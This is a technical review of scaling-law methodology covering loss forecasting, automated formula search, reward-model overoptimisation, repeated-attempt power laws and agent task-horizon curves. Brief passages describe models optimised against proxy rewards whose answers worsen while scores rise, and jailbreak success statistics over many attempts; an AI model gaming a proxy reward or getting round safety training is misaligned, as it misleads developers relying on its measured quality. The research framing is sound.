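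*ScAn-Bench* (2026) tests loss forecasts at 20 times the largest compute used in the fit, for language models and for models that match images with text. No combination of formula and run-selection method did best on both. With runs from a search that favours low losses, the standard formula predicted better for the image-text models, and a simple power law predicted better for the language models. The target losses come from a predictor trained on thousands of saved checkpoints, because real training would cost too much. This predictor's typical error for language models was 0.27, so small differences between formulas may not carry over to real runs.

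The number of test points can also overstate how well a scaling law has been tested. *RoboJEPA* (2026), which studies networks that predict the results of a robot's actions, fitted four forms to 47 checkpoints of models with up to 2 billion parameters. It then scored them on 33 checkpoints of larger models, 21 from a 4-billion-parameter model and 12 from an 8-billion-parameter one. A formula that is wrong about the 8-billion-parameter model will probably be wrong for all 12 of its checkpoints, so as a test of how loss depends on size, the 33 checkpoints are closer to two points than to 33. One of the four forms comes from *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which includes held-out points in every plot.

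A form also needs to be compared with strong alternatives. Barkeshli and colleagues compared their power laws with an exponential, $a+be^{-cx}$. The power law's squared error was 50 to 100 times lower for scaling with data and, with one exception, 5 to 100 times lower for scaling with network size. This is good evidence against an exponential, but a broken power law or a quadratic like Law 2 would have been much harder to beat.

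Comparisons between forms are also comparisons between ways of fitting them. The search in *Predictable Scale* ended with a formula of nine constants:

$$L=e^{a_3N^{\gamma}+b_3}+e^{a_2N^{\beta}+b_2}\,D^{-\exp(a_1N^{\alpha}+b_1)}.$$

The nine-constant formula had an average error of 0.50% on runs well outside the fitted range, including one with 25.1 billion parameters, against 2.68% for the standard formula. Videau and colleagues refitted both formulas to the same collection of runs, and the errors on seven distant runs were 2.43% and 2.46%. The nine-constant formula's error on those runs varied a lot between refits, with a standard deviation of 1.93 points. Inside the grid it did worse than the standard formula, with an error of 1.73% against 0.77%. The original work had estimated the constants in stages, starting from differences between neighbouring losses, while Videau and colleagues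 fitted them all at once. The nine-constant formula may well be good when fitted in stages, but then the evidence supports it only in combination with that procedure.

The choice of training runs also affects how accurately a law predicts. Videau and colleagues also fitted the laws to an L-shaped set of runs, made up of small networks trained on varying amounts of data and networks of varying sizes trained on little data. On their own grid, this cut the training compute to about a fifth. The standard formula's error on the three most distant runs rose from 5.17% to 14.63%, while their coupled form's error rose only from 0.70% to 1.15%.

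### Automated search

In *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a program to choose the form of the law. Their benchmark, SLDBench, consists of over 5,000 training experiments from earlier papers. Its tasks include predicting loss from the mixture of text sources, the number of experts in a network, the reuse of data, or the learning rate and batch size. The conference abstract mentions seven tasks, but *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight, as does *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026), which uses six of them.

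*Scaling Law Discovery (SLD)*, by Lin and Ye, describes an evolutionary program called SLDAgent. It starts with a simple formula, often a power law, and a standard solver. A language model proposes changes to the code of both, and the program runs each variant and keeps the best ones while preserving some variety. When a task contains several groups of experiments, the same formula must fit all of them, but each group gets its own coefficients. The benchmark scores the fitted law on unseen experiments at larger scales. SLDAgent predicted these more accurately than the human formula on every task.

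This is strong evidence that a program can produce useful forecasting formulas, but weaker evidence about their form. That is partly because SLDAgent also searches over the solver, which Lin and Ye say matters as much as the formula. Fitting the human formula with the evolved solver would show how much of the advantage comes from the formula alone. A better forecast also doesn't establish that a formula has the right form, and the benchmark can't check this because, as Lin and Ye note, even experts don't know the true best law for these tasks.

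The paper gives a different argument for one of the discovered laws. In its formula for fine-tuning, the amount of data $D$ appears only in the ratio $D/\theta_3$, so the constant $\theta_3$ is also an amount of data and is easier to interpret. A lack of sensible units is a good reason to reject a formula, but any function of $D/\theta_3$ would pass this check.

Automated search can also fail to find an adequate form. *Spend Less, Fit Better* dropped a task with a U-shaped curve because the available formulas fitted poorly even with all the training data.

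Meng and colleagues built a harder version of the benchmark. They collected 127 scenarios and kept 30 on which a fixed power law had an $R^2$ of at most 0.8. Given all the data, eight agents based on current language models had median scores between 0.72 and 0.75, compared with 0.455 for the fixed law. Meng and colleagues say that choosing tasks on which the fixed law does badly favours the agents. Even with an $R^2$ of 0.75, the typical error is half the spread of the test values.

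When each experiment used up part of the agents' budget according to the resources recorded for its training, their medians fell to between 0.24 and 0.57. The agents mostly chose less demanding runs, on which rival laws give similar predictions. In one case, the agent had to predict the errors of 22 groups of models at labelling parts of images. It chose eight runs in each of four groups that needed few resources and two small runs in each of 14 others, and assumed that all groups shared an exponent of 0.05. Its $R^2$ was −10.8, far worse than predicting the average every time, and those 14 groups accounted for 96% of the squared error. A few larger runs in them would have tested the assumption.

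Simple rules for choosing runs support the same conclusion. With a budget of 2% of the full cost, choosing the cheapest runs in every group gave the fixed law a median $R^2$ of −1.46, while choosing runs spread across each group's cost range gave −0.005. We would expect this from Kirkley's formula, because only variation in size within a group helps determine an exponent.

### Many formulas, one test set

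Held-out error is an unbiased estimate for a formula chosen without using it, but the lowest held-out error among many candidates tends to be too low. Suppose 100 formulas all have a true average error of 2%, and a small test set measures each one's error with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. If these measurement errors are independent, the lowest measured error will be about 1.25%. With 1,000 formulas, it will be about 1.03%. Real formulas often make similar mistakes on the same runs, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

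SLDBench v2 guards against this during a run by keeping the test results in a separate program. People can still select forms using the test results afterwards, when they compare scores. *Spend Less, Fit Better* took the ten forms with the highest mean $R^2$ on the SLDBench leaderboard for each of its six tasks. That is reasonable for studying which experiments to run, but those forms' leaderboard scores are now too optimistic because they were used to choose the forms.

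Repeated attempts by one agent raise the same problem. Meng and colleagues ran every system three times on each task. The sign of $R^2$ changed between attempts on 20% to 47% of tasks, depending on the system. The best of three attempts can therefore look good when a typical attempt would fail. They use medians for their main results and report the best of three separately.

A team that has compared many formulas can still get a fair test of the one it chose by holding out a second set of large training runs and using them only once, to test that formula.

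### An exponent fixed before the fit

None of these corrections would be necessary if theory supplied the exponent. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate how fast loss falls with training data from two properties of the text:

- Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. With $n$ preceding tokens, the remaining uncertainty above its floor falls as $n^{-\gamma}$.
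- Tokens that are further apart are less correlated. At a distance of $n$ tokens, the correlation falls as $n^{-\beta}$.

In a sample of $P$ tokens, chance produces correlations of about $P^{-1/2}$. A network can therefore learn from a token $n$ places back only if $n^{-\beta}$ is larger than $P^{-1/2}$, which limits it to distances up to about $P^{1/(2\beta)}$. Putting this distance into the first relation gives

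$$L-L_\infty\propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the floor. The derivation assumes that a network quickly learns to make good use of the tokens within reach, so that the limit on distance is what holds it back.

| Text | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (stories written by language models) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

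Cagnetta and colleagues then trained networks on increasing amounts of each text. The 95% intervals for the measured exponents overlapped the predicted ranges when the fits used all eight points on WikiText, or up to the first 10 of 12 points on TinyStories. The researchers expect the prediction to fail for large data sets, once the useful distance approaches the length of text the network can take as input.

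Cagnetta and colleagues also ran a test that is harder to pass by luck than matching a single exponent. They measured the loss separately for each number $n$ of preceding tokens, multiplied it by $n^{\gamma}$, and plotted it against $P/n^{2\beta}$. The curves fell onto one, as the theory requires, and usually stopped doing so when $\beta$ was moved outside its error bar. For one type of network on TinyStories, however, the curves agreed better with $\beta$ between 0.6 and 0.7. A value of 0.65 would make the predicted exponent 0.25, although that network's loss was still compatible with 0.185. They do not explain this discrepancy.

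The team still had to make some choices. Correlations in WikiText follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, and the team used the first because the useful distances fell in that range. They estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of trained networks because counting long sequences directly is not feasible. The rescaling also multiplies the full loss without subtracting the floor that appears in the derivation, so it can work only if the floor is small compared with the measured losses.

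The two predictions also differ by only 0.044, about 1.6 times their combined error, so the agreement on both texts is not yet strong evidence that the exponent follows the statistics of the text. Texts with more widely separated values of $\gamma/(2\beta)$ would test this better. Barkeshli and colleagues found power-law scaling on random walks, whose statistics need not contain power laws, so the mechanism can't be the only source of scaling laws. The experiments also covered useful distances of only a few tens of tokens, and it is unknown whether the theory holds for networks that process 100,000 tokens at a time.

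## Laws of model behaviour: reward, repeated attempts and task length

Researchers also fit short formulas to how good a trained model's answers are after optimisation against a learned reward, how often it solves a problem when given many attempts, and how long a task it can complete. These formulas describe averages over many prompts, problems or tasks, and an average can follow a law that none of the individual cases follow.

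### Optimising against an imperfect reward

Developers often train a language model against a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Because the reward model is only a proxy for people's judgement, its scores keep rising while the answers get worse if developers optimise against it hard enough. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels, then optimised against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights.

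They measured how far optimisation had moved the model by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of its answers before and after. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The first formula peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance.

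Gao and colleagues write that they chose these forms "through experimentation" with all the curves in their paper. For reinforcement learning, they tried several other forms, which fitted and extrapolated worse. They also left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which were barely better than chance and did not follow the trend. The formulas' good fit to the published curves is therefore evidence only that they summarise those curves.

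The best-of-$n$ formula also passed a real forecasting test. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and only then sampled up to $n=60{,}000$. The KL divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, so this sixtyfold increase in $n$ raises $d$, its square root, only from 2.43 to 3.16. The test could still have exposed a wrong choice between the best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning formulas. Suppose the best-of-$n$ formula has $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.15$ (invented values), and the constants of the reinforcement learning formula are set so that the two agree at $d=1$ and $d=2.43$. They then differ by at most 0.05 standard deviations of the gold reward from $n=2$ to 1,000, but by 0.15 at $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula had no equally strict test. Gao and colleagues fitted it at small $d$ and predicted larger $d$, but they had already used the full curves to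 choose its form.

A later comparison did not show which of the two formulas fits better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a model on preference data without a separate reward model, and measures quality by how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answers. The reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but it fit only about as well as a quadratic in $d$, which is essentially the best-of-$n$ formula.

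The choice between them affects practical advice. Suppose developers collect fresh preferences and retrain the proxy $k$ times, and each round covers a distance of $d/k$ with the same constants. Adding up the rounds gives

$$d(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k)\quad\text{or}\quad d\left(\alpha-\frac{\beta d}{k}\right).$$

Under the logarithmic form, the gain keeps growing with the number of rounds, although Gao and colleagues note that this can hold only up to some $k$. Under the quadratic form, the gain cannot exceed $\alpha d$.

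*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) instead proves a limit from theory. If the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, no method can gain more than $\sqrt2\,\sigma d$. The reinforcement learning formula exceeds this limit close to $d=0$, where $\alpha-\beta\ln d$ grows without bound. Gao and colleagues had already warned that the formula probably fails there.

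A second limit concerns the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. With $M$ comparisons, the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$, where $p$ is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues tested this by training proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recording the highest gold reward that each one reached. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, they compared four forms, each with two fitted constants:

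| Growth with $M$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt M$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The last two forms are clearly wrong. The first two are nearly tied, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fitted this proxy slightly better (0.954 against 0.951). A near tie is expected, because if the two curves agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise between those points. At 300 million comparisons, $\log M$ would predict a rise 14% larger than $\sqrt{\log M}$ does. $\sqrt{\log M}$ did fit significantly better for larger proxies with error-free labels, but much of the case for it comes from the derivation. These experiments test the height of the peak, not how the reward falls beyond it, which $\beta$ describes.

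### Why repeated attempts follow a power law

Suppose a model gets $k$ attempts at each problem and succeeds if any of them is right. In 2024 two groups found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of $k$. When most problems are solved, this quantity is close to the share still unsolved. One group studied mathematics problems, and the other studied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

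Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that a power law is surprising here, because if each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially with $k$. They found this exponential decline when they checked 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts individually.

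The power law arises because $p$ differs between problems. Suppose it follows a Beta$(a,b)$ distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. Multiplying this density by the failure probability $(1-p)^k$ just replaces $b$ with $b+k$, so the average failure rate is

$$F(k)=\frac{B(a,b+k)}{B(a,b)}=\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(b+k)}{\Gamma(a+b+k)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,k^{-a}.$$

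Here $B(a,b)$ is the integral of $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$ from 0 to 1, and $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. The last step holds for large $k$ because the ratio of the two gamma functions containing $k$ then approaches $k^{-a}$.

With $a=0.5$ and $b=1$, the failure rates are:

| Attempts | Average over all problems | Problem with $p=0.1$ | Problem with $p=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 90% | 99.9% |
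| 100 | 8.8% | 0.003% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.89% | practically 0 | 0.005% |

From 100 attempts to 10,000, the average failure rate falls tenfold, as $k^{-0.5}$ requires, but neither individual problem follows this law. After 100 attempts, about 84% of the remaining failures come from the tenth of problems with a success rate below 1%. The exponent describes how many problems in the benchmark are very hard for this model, not how fast the model solves any one of them.

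Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent $a$ if and only if the density of success rates is proportional to $p^{a-1}$ close to zero. This explains a known exception, in which the failure rate of jailbreak attempts on Meta's Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. Every prompt had succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of nearly hopeless prompts slowed the fall in the average.

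Extrapolating such a law is risky for the same reason. If a benchmark has 128 problems drawn from the distribution in the table, the hardest will typically have a success rate of about 1 in 34,000. Well beyond 34,000 attempts, only the hardest problems still affect the average failure rate, which then falls exponentially. If one of the problems is impossible, the average failure rate never drops below 0.8%. Over the first few hundred attempts, both cases would be hard to distinguish from the power law.

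The usual way to estimate the exponent is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the average and of $k$. Schaeffer and colleagues propose fitting the distribution of $p$ first and calculating the exponent from it. On simulated data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of the straight-line fit's. The method is weakest on the hardest problems. With 100 attempts each, success rates of 0.1% and 0.01% both usually produce no successes, so the estimated shape of the tail depends on the assumed family of distributions. The choice of family also depended on the data, since they found that good fits needed an extra scale parameter.

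They suggest that benchmarks might have such distributions because designers deliberately include problems of varied difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to take an interest in results that form a neat power law. The second reason is also a form of selection, and no correction to an individual fit would remove it.

### Success against task length

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. It takes a task's length $t$ to be the time a person needs for it, and fits a logistic curve in the logarithm of $t$:

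$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

An agent's 50% time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR estimated that this horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. METR had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with confidence. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) reanalysed METR's public data, whose newer release has 228 tasks. Of the 20 models with enough repeated runs in that release, ten had 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes.

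Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If a long task is a series of steps and any of them can end the attempt, the chance of failing in the next minute of human work, called the *hazard*, may be constant. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, $S(t)=2^{-t/h}$, where $h$ is the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is about a third of $h$. METR's ratio of between a quarter and a sixth counts against a constant hazard. Zhao reports that later researchers fitted a Weibull curve, $S(t)=2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$, which equals Ord's when $\kappa=1$ and has a declining hazard when $\kappa<1$. Hamilton found values of $\kappa$ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and in 2026 Ord concluded that hazards probably decline as a task goes on.

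The forms differ most at high reliability. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours. The logistic curve matches both horizons with $\beta=0.86$, and the Weibull curve does so with $\kappa=0.70$, but the half-life curve can match only the 50% horizon.

| Required success rate | Half-life | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
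| 80% | 3.2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 95% | 44 minutes | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 12 seconds | 3 seconds |

If horizons keep doubling every 207 days and the curves keep their shape, agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length 3.5 years after reaching 50% under the half-life curve, 4.4 years under the logistic and 4.9 years under the Weibull. METR's data aren't enough to tell which curve is right, because the curves diverge in the range METR could not measure reliably. Variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length matters even more. According to Zhao, Moss found that allowing for it moves the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

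Such differences also undermine the conclusion that hazards decline. Suppose every task has a constant hazard $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ varies between tasks with an exponential distribution of mean $1/h$. The average success rate is then

$$S(t)=\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,h\,e^{-h\lambda}\,d\lambda=\frac{1}{1+t/h},$$

which is METR's logistic curve with $\beta=1$. Each task has its own half-life, but the average falls more slowly at long lengths because the successes there come mostly from low-hazard tasks. Zhao proves that a mixture of constant hazards can produce any logistic curve with $\beta\le1$, and that hazards which rise during every task can produce the same curve. Measuring it more precisely would not help.

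Repeated runs of the same task help test whether the hazard is constant. With a constant hazard $\lambda$, two runs of a task of length $t$ both succeed with probability $e^{-2\lambda t}$, which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long with the same hazard. If doubling the length does not have the same effect as requiring two successes, the hazard is not constant. In METR's older release, results for all five of the strongest models pointed to rising hazards. In the newer release, so did results for three of the five models that Zhao could test in the same way. But when Zhao kept only tasks with human times that METR had measured rather than estimated, none of the ten strongest models in the newer release gave a clear result.

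All of this assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a similar one-hour task. Zhao tested the equivalent assumption in preregistered experiments on chains of arithmetic. Each step multiplied the previous result by a number from one list and added a number from another. Some chains had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short chain and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. gpt-oss-20b got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when the chain had 96 steps.

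The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A model's chance of failing at step 20 can therefore depend on the length of the whole task. A curve that assigns each step a fixed hazard cannot describe this, even if the hazard differs between steps. These are arithmetic exercises, so the effect may be larger or smaller on METR's tasks. METR's data record only whether an agent finished, and Zhao proves that such data usually cannot reveal this kind of effect.

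### Testing a fitting procedure on simulated data

One can check whether a fitting procedure would find the right answer by giving it data for which the answer is known:

1. Choose a true law and a noise level.
2. Simulate a data set with the same sizes and number of runs as the real one.
3. Apply the whole procedure, including any choice between forms.
4. Repeat many times and count how often the conclusion is right.

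Such tests can reveal a faulty method. Before one experiment, Zhao disclosed that an estimator had been biased in simulations and that its intervals had missed the true value in two of four runs. Zhao relied mainly on directly comparing short and long chains instead. Tests are more informative when some of the simulated data break the method's assumptions. Schaeffer and colleagues included cases where the true success rates did not follow the distribution they were fitting, and their method still did well.

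He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used a simulation to support a claim about exponents. They trained models by reinforcement learning to use tools, and varied the number of environments, the number of tasks, and the number of attempts at each task in each environment. For each quantity $D$, they fitted

$$L=K D^{-\alpha}+L_\infty,\qquad L=-\ln(\text{success rate}),$$

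to six values of $D$ with three seeds each, or 18 points. On mathematics and code, the exponent was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. They claim only that this order is general, not the values. Three constants fitted to six sizes might be so unstable that the order is luck, so they simulated data with the same design. The procedure recovered the correct order in 99.8% of the replicas.

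He and colleagues do not describe the simulated curves or the noise. A figure like this applies only if the real curves have the simulated form, the real noise is similar in size and equally independent between runs, and the true exponents are about as far apart as the simulated ones. The bootstrap interval for the difference between the first two exponents implies a standard error of about 0.02. If the true difference were 0.03 instead of 0.15, the two estimates would be in the wrong order about 7% of the time.

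The choice of form matters as well. He and colleagues also tried multiplying the three terms together, combining the three quantities into one, and adding a second power law for each quantity. They rejected all three forms based on their fit to the data. A test of the whole procedure would make these choices again in every replica and include data from curves that are not power laws.

Even a 0.2% failure rate is surprisingly high. A difference of 0.15 is more than seven standard errors, so if the errors are normally distributed, the order should almost never reverse. Either the procedure occasionally fails badly, or the simulated noise was larger than the published error bars imply.

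A simulation also cannot reveal problems in the real measurements. In a preliminary experiment with the same model and the same kind of task, success rose from 28.1% with 64 environments to 31.2% with 256. He and colleagues report that between those sizes in the main experiment, $L$ fell with slopes of 0.38 and 0.37 on logarithmic axes. Slopes that steep would have raised success from 28.1% to about 47%. The preliminary experiment may have used different numbers of tasks and attempts, but He and colleagues report that the environment exponent stays between 0.36 and 0.42 when those numbers vary from a quarter to twice their usual values. They do not explain the discrepancy, which concerns the largest of the three exponents.
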